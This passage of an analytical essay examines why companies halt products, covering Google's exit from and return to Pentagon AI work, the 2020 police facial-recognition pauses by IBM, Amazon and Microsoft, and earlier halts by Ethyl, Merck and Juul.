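Google's exit seems to have done little to slow the programme. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, told staff by email that an unnamed technology company would take over the image-recognition work. That company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, though not on its AI services, so Google could still earn some money from Maven. Google had cooperated with the Pentagon on the handover and its internal ethics review had approved the arrangement, according to The Intercept.

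Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the programme's best-known contractor. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded it a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The new limit averages roughly $250 million a year over the five years. Actual spending may be lower, and the system does much more than label video, but Black's 2017 forecast now looks reasonable, though several years early.

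There is little sign that the Pentagon went without the software. It allocated another $100 million to Maven a month after the contract became public, and Google's notice period gave it nine months to find a replacement among companies that had wanted the work from the start. A new supplier must have spent some time learning what Google's team already knew. Google's halt changed who did the work and perhaps delayed some of it by months.

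### How Google returned to military AI

Google's pledge on weapons lasted six years and eight months. During that time, its cloud division sold more and more freely to governments and armed forces, and more of the technology it sold came from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. TIME reported that in 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, which they believed broke the company's own rules.

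On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the change, does not mention the removal. It argues that AI has become a general-purpose technology, that democracies should lead its development amid global competition, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

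Another criterion in the new principles is whether a project requires custom research or relies on widely available technology. Maven needed a team of engineers to visit an air base and refine the software with its users. A general model such as Gemini, Google's main AI system, can serve a military customer with much less custom work, so many fewer employees have to knowingly take part.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to build prototypes, some of them for "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described the terms, using documents The Intercept had sued to obtain. In December the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal for its staff that ran on Gemini. Daily users rose from 80,000 at launch to 1.5 million by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon's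 AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

Google went further in April 2026, when it agreed that the military could use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which the War Department (formerly the Defense Department) issued on 1 May, lists Google among eight companies with such agreements.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's agreement with the Pentagon says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that nothing in the agreement obliges the Pentagon to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from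 doing something lawful. Google had left Maven in 2018, saying it could not control how the military would use it, but in 2026 it gave up much of its control over a far more capable system.

When news of the likely deal leaked, close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing it. They argued that Google could avoid contributing to serious harm only by refusing all classified work. More than 20 of the signers were directors, senior directors or vice-presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

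### Why the second protest failed

On the published figures, revenue share cannot explain Google's reversal, because the contract it gave up and the one it later accepted were both small. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400 billion, so the full $200 million of the July contract came to 0.05 per cent of a year's sales, less than a third of the share that the hoped-for $250 million would have had in 2018. Google has not disclosed the value of the classified agreement. Military demand for AI had plainly grown, and a portal with 1.5 million daily users could turn into a substantial account, so the military business may have had higher expected growth in 2026 than Maven did.

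Google's staff later had less power to pressure the company over military work. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had learned from the episode and had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs across the industry had made jobs less secure. In 2024 Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 it never told staff plainly that it was negotiating with the Pentagon, so some did not know there was anything to protest.

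The numbers fit this explanation. Alphabet's workforce had nearly doubled since 2018, so 1,000 signers were about 0.5 per cent of it, compared with 4 per cent for the Maven letter. Some employees probably now accept military work that they would have opposed eight years earlier, which may explain part of the fall. Fear also contributed. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026, told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of reprisals and that in principle she could never criticise Google, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of the interviews. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

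Google could also point to its rivals. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon did so too. When most of an industry has signed, an employee who objects has fewer places to go and the next company to sign attracts less attention. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that, after the backlash against OpenAI's deal, Google was simply hoping people had moved on. Competition strengthens the case for signing, but it did not keep Google in Maven. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all competed for the contract in 2017, and Google still decided to leave the following year, when staff were threatening to quit in large numbers.

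A company that refused now also had to consider how the government might punish it. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for rejecting the same terms. By September it was preparing to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Nolan noted that Google could now argue that refusing would expose it to legal and business risks. Google's withdrawal in 2018 had drawn criticism in Washington, and Pichai had visited defence officials to ease tensions, but the government had not punished the company.

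Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025 and signed the prototype contract that July, but the government did not retaliate against Anthropic until early 2026. Fear of similar treatment may explain the loose terms that Google accepted in April, but not its earlier decision to return to military work. The decline in staff power began earlier and is consistent with every step. It probably made the return possible, while the growing market and the example of rivals made it attractive.

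Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, thinks staff could still have stopped the deal. He spent two months campaigning against it and described the attempt in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He reasoned that Pichai might listen if a few people Google could hardly replace were ready to leave, and that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, might be enough on his own. Turner wrote 25 pages of alternative contract language with mechanisms for oversight, and proposed that Dean lead a body to review military uses. Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but by Turner's account he did not champion the proposal. Turner also wrote to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who referred him to two policy staff. They had done nothing with the proposal when Google signed.

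Turner's belief that Dean could have blocked the agreement is untested, and Turner was not a neutral observer. But he does identify a difference between the two protests. In 2018 thousands of engineers could each threaten Google with a small loss, and the combined loss outweighed a contract worth an hour of its revenue. In 2026 the collective threat was weaker, and most of the remaining power lay with a few senior people who had much more to lose by using it.

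Others left without changing the outcome. A Google director resigned over the Pentagon work in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Liguori resigned in October, having stopped work the day after Google announced the agreement (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, resigned the same month and told the BBC that Google's oversight was insufficient for classified settings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*). Google answered that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles, which no longer rule out weapons.

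## Refusing one class of buyer: facial recognition and the police

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States and abroad. In the second week of June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on facial recognition. Google had given up a single contract two years earlier. IBM now dropped a type of product, while Amazon and Microsoft refused police customers and looked to Congress to pass a law on the technology's use.

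Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a string of numbers and measures how closely it matches others. A phone that unlocks for its owner makes a one-to-one comparison. Detectives usually want a one-to-many search, which compares one face, such as one from a shop's security camera, with a whole database. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used Amazon's software to search more than 300,000 mug shots. Every search showed deputies five possible matches, however weak the matches were, according to the Daily Herald's *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*. Critics feared wrongful arrests, particularly of Black people. *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement* (Boghani, 2020) reported that a federal study of algorithms from 99 companies found that many of the American ones misidentified women and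 people of colour more often.

### Three announcements in four days

On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". This applied to every buyer, not only the police, and the letter set no date or condition for a return. A spokesperson told Consumer Reports that IBM would stop developing and updating the products as well as selling them, though it might go on working on software that recognised objects. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* reports that IBM would also keep supporting existing clients.

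Amazon followed on 10 June with a two-paragraph statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition for a year, hoping that Congress would write rules in that time. Organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children could continue to use it. Rekognition is an image-analysis service that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, launched in 2016.

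A day later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the *Washington Post* in a live interview that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to American police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". He began his answer by admitting that Microsoft did not sell it to them anyway (Bekker 2020, *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police*).

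| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stopped | General-purpose facial recognition, for all buyers | Police use of its facial recognition | Sales to US police departments |
| What it kept | Existing clients, object recognition, anything not "general purpose" | Work with groups seeking missing children and trafficking victims | Federal agencies, police abroad, other police software |
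| When the halt would end | No date or condition | After one year | When a suitable national law is in place |
| Police income given up | Little or none | Never published | None at the time |

IBM's wording looked the broadest, but IBM never defined "general purpose". Krishna's letter also recommended that police adopt body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques". Computer Weekly's *Technology firms come under scrutiny for ties to law enforcement* pointed out that IBM had been developing crime-prediction software since the 1990s. IBM was therefore promoting one police technology that it sold while giving up another.

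### What each company gave up

An unnamed source told CNBC that IBM's facial recognition business did not bring in significant revenue and that the decision to close it was both commercial and ethical, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *IBM Jumps on BLM Bus, Drops Failing Facial Biz* (2020). Computer Weekly found that IBM had already removed facial recognition from its publicly available programming tools in September 2019, nine months before the letter. A source told Reuters that IBM had made its decisions over several months, according to The Express Tribune.

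The Floyd protests therefore explain when and how IBM announced its exit better than they explain the exit itself. The exit resembles Kodak's retirement of Kodachrome more than DuPont's retreat from CFCs, although IBM, unlike Kodak, faced a moral objection. Stephanie Hare, an independent researcher, told a conference that month that technology companies are always dropping unprofitable products but do not usually write to Congress about it. IBM's letter may have mattered more as lobbying than as a sacrifice.

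Microsoft gave up no current sales but did give up some expected growth, because it had a good product and had tried to sell it to law enforcement. In US government tests in 2018, a Microsoft algorithm was one of the two best at finding a face in a database of millions, with 99 per cent accuracy. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System* describes emails, obtained through a lawsuit, in which Microsoft courted the federal Drug Enforcement Administration from September 2017 to December 2018. Microsoft gave demonstrations and a training session at its offices in Virginia. The agency tried the software but had not bought it by November 2018, partly because it had seen the FBI criticised for using facial recognition.

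The June pledge did not cover that kind of customer. FedScoop reported that when an interviewer pressed Smith on federal law enforcement, he promised only that Microsoft would not supply the technology where it would lead to bias. Microsoft also kept its partnership with the New York police on a surveillance network called the Domain Awareness System. Eighteen activist groups asked it to end that work (Vanian, 2020, *Civil rights groups urge Microsoft to end NYPD partnership*).

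Amazon is the only one of the three that was actively selling facial recognition to the police, and it has never published what it earned from them. It may not have known how many police customers it had. In a September 2019 interview with Frontline, Andy Jassy, the head of AWS, said that it did not have "a large number of police departments" using the technology and that he did not think anyone knew the total. Police could combine Rekognition with any other AWS service without identifying themselves as police.

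In the one case where the price is public, Washington County paid about $700 to upload its mug shots and then about $7 a month for all its searches, more than 1,000 of them in 2018. If all of the roughly 18,000 state and local police agencies in the United States had paid the same $7 a month, or $84 a year, Amazon would have earned about $1.5 million a year, less than three minutes of its 2019 sales. That estimate doesn't account for the far greater number of searches large forces would have run, or for live video, which costs more to analyse than still photographs. But even if the average agency had spent a hundred times as much, the total would have been about 0.05 per cent of Amazon's revenue.

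Expected growth is harder to dismiss, since Amazon hoped to sell the system across the country. In 2017 an AWS account manager offered to introduce the Washington County programmer who had built the system to an executive at a body-camera company. Software that scanned every face an officer passed would have been a much bigger product than one that searched old mug shots. Even so, the police market would have had to be enormous to matter to a company with $280 billion in sales, so on any reasonable estimate facial recognition for the police was peripheral to Amazon.

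### Why Amazon kept a tiny line for two years

Small size alone does not explain why companies drop products. Amazon's facial recognition line was small, yet the company kept selling it to police in 2018 despite protests. That year the ACLU and nearly 100 other organisations asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to governments. In June its own employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, that they were "troubled" by the sales to police and wanted Amazon to stop them. *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement* (Gray, 2018) reported that they also wanted AWS to drop Palantir as a customer. Google gave way to its staff over Project Maven the same month.

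Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS, replied to the campaigners in a blog post. He argued that nobody had reported any police abuse of Rekognition and that other companies also sold such services, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon responds to call to stop marketing facial recognition to police*. Speaking to staff in November, Jassy defended the sales. In May 2019 shareholders voted down two non-binding proposals, one of them to bar sales to government agencies. Dozens of AI researchers, including a former principal scientist at Amazon, signed a letter that year asking the company to stop selling to law enforcement.

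Jassy gave the fullest defence in the Frontline interview. He argued that police should have the most advanced technology, that facial recognition had already helped find hundreds of missing children and trafficking victims, and that a tool's potential for misuse was no reason to withhold it. Amazon advised police to rely only on matches with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent, and to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. Amazon would cut off any customer that misused the technology from all of AWS. He repeated that nobody had reported any misuse in two and a half years.

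That record is weaker evidence than Jassy suggested, because a suspect usually cannot know that software picked out his face. Boghani described a man in Florida who learned of it only when he questioned the detectives in his case under oath. Menegus reported in *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined* that Washington County, the one police client Amazon had acknowledged, also did not follow the company's advice. The county had removed the confidence scores from its deputies' screens.

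Amazon was also still investing in its police business shortly before the halt. Early in 2020, AWS spent "significant resources" reviewing its legal terms for law enforcement and consulted police customers and civil society groups about them. Companies do not usually review terms for customers they are about to turn away, so Amazon probably meant to keep selling to police that spring.

Amazon may have kept selling facial recognition to police to protect its chances of winning much larger government contracts. AWS was competing for the Pentagon's $10 billion JEDI contract, among others, and the officials awarding those contracts might have worried about a supplier that cut off lawful public customers when activists objected. No published Amazon document confirms this, and Jassy may simply have believed what he said. Either reason would have outweighed a few million dollars of police revenue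 and made the product harder to drop than its sales suggest.

The line was the same size in June 2020 as in May, but the likely losses from keeping it had grown. On 3 June The Intercept (2020) reported that it had repeatedly asked Amazon and Jassy whether police could use Rekognition to identify people protesting against them. Amazon's customers and staff were asking what the company would do about racism in policing, and they could now compare its answer with IBM's. In the net-cost formula, the profit lost stayed close to zero while the losses avoided rose sharply within a fortnight. This is an inference from the timing, since Amazon never explained its decision beyond the two paragraphs, but nothing else about the product seems to have changed that quickly.

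### Waiting for Congress

Amazon and Microsoft both linked their halts to a law they wanted Congress to pass. The request may have been sincere. Microsoft had been asking for regulation since July 2018, almost two years before Floyd's death. In December 2018, Microsoft's *Facial recognition* warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" in which technology companies would have to choose between social responsibility and market success. Only a law would also bind less scrupulous rivals.

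Microsoft had also turned down at least one sale. In April 2019 Smith disclosed that it had refused to supply a Californian police agency that wanted to scan faces whenever its officers stopped someone. The refusal cost little, but no protest had forced Microsoft to make it. Around the same time, Microsoft approved a deal with an American prison.

Others suspected that the companies wanted to write the rules. In late 2019, Bezos said Amazon's policy team was drafting regulations to offer to lawmakers. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future took Amazon's offer to help Congress "if requested" as a sign that its lawyers hoped to write a law friendly to its business. The ACLU criticized Microsoft for supporting a California facial recognition bill that the ACLU thought would expand surveillance by both police and companies. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, urged Microsoft to stop promoting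 bills that would "legitimize and expand" police use (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

A moderate national law would have helped both companies commercially. San Francisco and several other cities had banned their police from using facial recognition, and a federal law that permitted it under conditions might have slowed the spread of such bans. Companies with large legal departments can also meet rules on testing, training and disclosure more easily. Such a law could also have hurt Clearview AI, a start-up that identified people by searching billions of photographs copied from websites without their consent. If it was "grounded in human rights", it might well have prohibited Clearview's methods while allowing Microsoft's.

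The two readings are hard to separate, because a company that sincerely wanted rules and one that wanted to profit from them would have made much the same public statements. The bills each company supported are better evidence. Microsoft's support for the Californian bill fits the commercial reading, but it also fits what Microsoft had always said, that it wanted regulation and not a ban. The case for calling this pre-emption is weaker than it was for DuPont, which stood to earn large sums from the limits it supported.

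Amazon wrote that Congress "appears ready" to act, presumably referring to the Democrats' police reform package, which IBM also urged Congress to pass. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition* reported that the package would have limited federal officers' use of the software and banned them from combining it with body cameras. It would not have been the general law Microsoft wanted. The House of Representatives passed the package in June 2020 and again in March 2021, but the Senate passed neither version. Congress has still not enacted a national law on police facial recognition.

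Cities and states did more than the companies. By May 2021 more than a dozen places, including Boston, Minneapolis, New Orleans, Vermont and Virginia, had banned police from using facial recognition, according to ACLU (2021). The sociologist Peter Fussey, who had studied police trials of the technology in London, thought IBM's exit made it harder to argue that regulating facial recognition was hostile to innovation. The companies' decisions may therefore have helped local campaigners a little, although the protests were pushing both legislators and companies in the same direction.

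One clear strength of making a halt conditional on a law is that the halt continues by default. Microsoft promised to stay stopped until Congress acted, so each year without action has extended its halt. DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop if the evidence became strong enough, and it went on selling while that condition was unmet. DuPont also judged for itself whether its condition had been met, whereas Microsoft cannot pass the law.

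The weakness of this promise is that any law, permissive or strict, would end the halt unless Microsoft judged that it was not sufficiently grounded in human rights. A company therefore has a reason to support a permissive law, and campaigners who want a permanent ban have a reason to distrust the promise.

### Amazon's ban after the first year

A deadline, by contrast, forces a public decision. Amazon's one-year ban on police use of its facial recognition software was due to end on 10 June 2021. A week before Amazon announced its plans, a coalition of activist groups called on it to stop the sales permanently. On 18 May Amazon extended the ban "until further notice" without giving a reason, according to Courthouse News' *Amazon to Extend Ban on Police Use of Face Recognition Tech*. The extension has no end date, so Amazon no longer has to announce whether it will renew the ban.

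The ban had already become narrower than the June 2020 announcement, which referred to "police use" without qualification. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found in a Justice Department inventory that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition, in a programme called Project Tyr. Amazon answered that its ban had only ever applied to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked old copies of the service terms. The 24 June 2020 copy did not mention the ban, and the wording about criminal investigations first appeared in the 26 June copy, sixteen days after the announcement.

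According to the inventory, the FBI was looking for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and video it had lawfully acquired. Rekognition can do much of that without comparing faces, so the disclosure does not prove that the FBI was using facial recognition. The FBI declined to comment. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the ban covered federal agencies, but Amazon's reply did not settle the question.

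The AWS terms from May 2026 still forbid "police departments" to use face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. But they also set rules for any "law enforcement agency" that uses it for this purpose. A trained person must review a match before anyone acts on it, the agency must publicly disclose its use, and it may not track a particular person over time without independent review, except in an emergency. Those rules would be pointless if the ban covered every law enforcement agency, so the terms appear to allow Amazon to sell face comparison to the FBI for criminal investigations. No published evidence shows that it has done so.

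Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, has alleged in a British lawsuit that the company also sold the service to UK police. Amazon denies this, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

### IBM's return through a British contract

On 28 June 2023 IBM signed a contract with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to run a platform for matching fingerprints and faces. The project has five stages, according to the award notice (Home Office, 2023). The early stages cover fingerprint searches for the police. The third moves the immigration service's records to the platform and installs a facial recognition algorithm, and the fifth covers facial matching for law enforcement. The notice listed a price of £65.7 million, which the Home Office later corrected to £54.7 million.

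Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* compares the contract with IBM's earlier statements. In September 2020 IBM described one-to-many matching as the kind of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance" and called for American export controls to keep the technology from governments that would abuse it. The Home Office platform does one-to-many matching, comparing a person's photograph with a database.

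IBM denied any conflict. Its spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, said the company still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition and that the platform would help police and immigration officers identify suspects from stored records. He also said the platform could not take in video, which scanning a crowd would normally require. That limit matters because a system that checks a suspect's photograph against a database is less intrusive than one that checks everybody who walks past a camera.

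Still, the defence relies heavily on the undefined phrase "general purpose", which can exclude anything IBM builds for one customer. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* observed that if IBM defined the term now, it would risk appearing to change its commitment after the fact. The award notice does not name the supplier of the face algorithm, so IBM may have been integrating another company's product. That would be consistent with its promise not to develop its own, but in 2020 Krishna had also condemned the use of other vendors' software for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Campaigners objected to the police searching databases of faces, and IBM is now helping the police to do that, so the contract is a reversal in substance, though arguably not in wording.

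The money does not explain IBM's return to facial recognition well. The Home Office contract is worth about $14 million a year over its first five years, or some 0.02 per cent of IBM's 2023 revenue, and much of the work concerns fingerprints. The facial recognition line IBM gave up had also earned little. The contract's first term runs until mid-2028, and the Home Office may extend it by up to three years.

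### Microsoft's rules today

Microsoft's halt has held up best. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its face service still forbids use "by or for" state and local police in the United States. Every customer who creates the service must accept that condition and apply to Microsoft for access to facial recognition. Microsoft has also extended its restrictions to prohibit police anywhere in the world from running live facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras, and in 2024 it applied similar rules to the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud, as Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reported.

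The exceptions are considerable, however. Outside the American police ban, governments may use the service to help prosecute or defend a suspect already in custody, to respond to an emergency that threatens someone's life, or to look for missing people and victims of crime. The ban on American police covers state and local forces but not federal agencies, which Smith also left out in 2020. Smith promised to wait for a "national law" before ending the ban, but the note now refers to "strong regulation, grounded in human rights". A federal agency's rule, or perhaps a set of state laws, could fit that description, so Microsoft could claim to have kept its promise without Congress acting.

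Microsoft had no American police customers to lose in 2020, and nothing in its published terms suggests that the ban has become expensive since. Keeping the ban is therefore only modest evidence of restraint. But Google returned to military work within seven years of leaving Maven, so a company can abandon a promise even when the business it covers is small. Microsoft's ban has survived partly because the company wrote it into its contract terms, where any customer or reporter who compared versions could see a change.

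### Who sold to the police instead

American police did not depend on these three companies. Before Amazon entered the market, they were already running searches, often against state or FBI databases, on systems from the biometric identification specialists Cognitec, IDEMIA and NEC. Researchers at Georgetown University's law school counted at least 52 state or local agencies that had used such systems by 2016. Google had no police customers to give up either, because it had declined since 2018 to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service. Amazon made the technology cheap and easy enough for a small sheriff's office to set up in three weeks.

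NEC and Clearview both said in June 2020 that they would continue to serve American police. Clearview told the *New York Times* that more than 600 law enforcement agencies were using its app by January 2020, far more than Amazon ever acknowledged. In March 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that Clearview had run nearly a million searches for American police. This is the company's own figure and does not show how many searches led to an arrest, but it is hard to reconcile with a general fall in use. No agency publishes a national count of police searches, so nobody can say precisely how much use has grown.

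On the day Smith announced Microsoft's halt, he warned that if responsible companies "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand", they would not necessarily serve the country or Black Americans well. Police could replace a supplier more easily than the Pentagon had for Project Maven, where it had to find a new contractor and hand over unfinished work. A police force that lost Rekognition could sign up with a supplier that already had hundreds of police customers. Clearview's product was more intrusive than Rekognition because it could identify people who had never been arrested. Police forces that stopped using facial recognition altogether usually did so because a city council or state legislature had told them to.

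## Halts that hit a main product

DuPont, Monsanto, Google and Amazon each gave up something small. The strong claim would be refuted by a company that stopped selling something large that it could have kept. Three companies come close. In 1925 Ethyl stopped selling its only product, in 2004 Merck withdrew a drug that brought in a ninth of its revenue, and in 2019 Juul dropped its best-selling flavour. 3M left one group of persistent chemicals in 2000 and stopped making the whole family by the end of 2025. Both lines were small, but lawsuits over the chemicals will cost 3M far more than the lines were earning.

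| Halt | Share of revenue | Trigger | Legal position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl, leaded petrol additive, 1925 | 100% | Deaths of workers | Local bans, no federal power to ban | Sales resumed in 1926 |
| 3M, PFOS chemicals, 2000 | 2% | PFOS in human blood, deaths in a rat study | Pressure from the EPA, no ban close | Permanent |
| Merck, Vioxx, 2004 | 11% | Heart risk in a clinical trial | Free to continue, probably with a warning | Permanent |
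| Juul, mint pods, 2019 | About 70% of US sales | Data on teenage use | Federal restrictions on the way | Restrictions took effect in three months |
| 3M, all PFAS manufacture, 2022 | 3.8% | Lawsuits and tightening rules | No general ban | Manufacture ended in 2025, use continues |

### Ethyl's year off the market

Tiny amounts of tetraethyl lead in petrol stop engines from knocking, which lets carmakers build more powerful engines. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors (GM) discovered this in 1921, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. In August 1924 GM joined Standard Oil of New Jersey, now part of ExxonMobil, to market it through the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation.

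Two months later, workers making the additive at a Standard refinery in New Jersey went violently insane. Kovarik, in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, reports five deaths there. *Ethyl lead gas history* reports seven, plus ten at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton, Ohio. A Standard spokesman advised reporters to say nothing about the matter, in the public interest. The reporters ignored him, and *The Ethyl Controversy* (Kovarik, 1993) credits the newspapers with setting the agenda for the dispute that followed.

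Ethyl suspended sales of its lead additive for petrol in early May 1925, shortly before a conference on the additive that the US Surgeon General had called for 20 May. At the conference's request, he appointed seven experts to report on the dangers of selling leaded petrol to the public. He wanted their answer "if possible by January 1 next", according to *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926). They delivered it on 17 January 1926, and the Public Health Service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat. Ethyl resumed sales that year.

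New York City and a few other places had banned leaded petrol after the refinery deaths, but no federal agency had the power to do so. *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation* shows that even the safety rules from the investigation were only proposals for each state to adopt. Ethyl could therefore have kept selling leaded petrol in most of the country in 1925, with some risk that more states would ban it. On the two-year test, the halt was largely voluntary.

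The halt also stopped everything Ethyl sold. A stand-alone company might not have survived a year without income, but Ethyl's owners, GM and Standard, were two of the largest companies in America. A subsidiary doesn't usually shut itself down without asking its owners, so the additive's importance is probably best measured against their business. Ethyl was little more than two years old, and its revenue and profit were trivial beside theirs. The additive was still important to their expected growth, since they hoped to see it in most of the country's petrol, and by the 1950s the profits ran into billions.

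Patents also helped Ethyl. No rival could sell tetraethyl lead while Ethyl had halted sales, so drivers went back to ordinary petrol and Ethyl still had a market in 1926. Google and Amazon had no similar patent protection.

A temporary halt costs much less than a permanent one. If a pause delays a business's future profits by a year, then at a discount rate of 8 per cent the owners lose about 7 per cent of its value. They may gain more than that if the pause reduces a threat to the business. Suppose that continuing to sell during the scandal would have carried a 20 per cent chance of states permanently closing the market. Pausing would have paid for itself if the committee's verdict cut that chance to below about 14 per cent.

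The arrangement was stronger than DuPont's promise about "reputable evidence" in one respect, because someone other than the company judged the evidence. But the committee had only about seven months, and its investigators examined only some 250 drivers and garage workers. They could have detected acute poisoning, but not slow damage to a whole population. The committee wanted the government to continue investigating, but the industry paid for most of the research for decades afterwards. The United States did not ban lead in petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

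A company that halts a product pending a study usually restarts unless the study finds harm. A short study is likely to miss harm that develops slowly, so the halt is likely to end even if the product is unsafe. In Ethyl's case, the study also gave the company an official answer to its critics, which it would not have had if it had kept selling.

### Merck withdraws Vioxx

Vioxx was an arthritis drug that was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. Merck, one of the largest American drug companies, sold $2.5 billion of it in 2003, about 11 per cent of its revenue (Taipei Times, 2004). Merck didn't publish profits by product, but analysts estimated that Vioxx earned $1.2 billion, or 18 per cent of net income. Vioxx sales in the second quarter of 2004 were 18 per cent lower than a year earlier. But Merck's best-selling drug, the cholesterol treatment Zocor, was due to lose its patent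 protection in 2006, which made the company's other big products more important.

Merck was testing whether Vioxx stopped colon growths from coming back, and was using the same trial to check the drug's effect on the heart. It assigned patients at random to Vioxx or a placebo. For the first 18 months the two groups had similar numbers of heart attacks and strokes, but after that the Vioxx patients had more, according to Merck's *2004 Annual Report*. Merck stopped the trial, and on 30 September 2004 it immediately withdrew the drug worldwide.

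No regulator had asked Merck to withdraw Vioxx. That summer the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told CBS News that it planned no immediate action and that the label already mentioned heart risks. Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, said that the company could probably have kept selling Vioxx with the new findings on the label, but that patients had other treatments and withdrawal was "the responsible course to take" (CNN/Money (2004)). In February 2005, the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that the balance of benefit and risk supported marketing Vioxx in the United States.

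Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx was a halt and not just a recall. Johnson & Johnson had fixed Tylenol with better packaging, but Merck could not do the same for Vioxx and never brought the drug back.

If Merck had kept Vioxx on the market, it could probably have held on to at most half of the drug's sales. Pfizer kept selling Celebrex, which worked in a similar way, with stronger warnings, and its sales roughly halved in 2005. The evidence against Vioxx was worse. Half of Vioxx's sales would still have brought Merck about $600 million a year in profit, or 9 per cent of its total.

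Merck's immediate costs were modest for its size. It took an after-tax charge of $552.6 million, mainly for customer refunds, and estimated that it lost $700 million to $750 million in sales in the last quarter of 2004. It still earned $5.8 billion that year.

Merck's shares fell by nearly 27 per cent in a day when it withdrew Vioxx, which took about $27 billion off the company's value. Ten years of Vioxx profits at $1.2 billion a year would have been worth about $8 billion at an 8 per cent discount rate, so lost profit from the drug can explain less than a third of the fall. Much of the rest was probably fear of lawsuits. Merck estimated that 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx, and one plaintiff sued as soon as the company announced the withdrawal. Merck would have owed damages for past sales even if it had kept the drug on the market, so most of the $27 billion reflects the bad news about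 the drug rather than the cost of halting it.

### Juul and a ban that was already coming

Juul Labs, then the leading American maker of e-cigarettes, sold its nicotine liquid in small flavoured pods. Its rapid growth coincided with a rise in teenage vaping, which brought investigations and lawsuits (Gaber, Gammon and colleagues, 2022, *JUUL’s 2019 removal of mint-flavored pods and changes to the retail environment*). In November 2018 Juul took its creme, cucumber, fruit and mango pods out of shops, and in October 2019 it stopped selling them online, according to CSP Daily News. Juul kept selling mint, and some customers who had bought the other flavours presumably switched to it.

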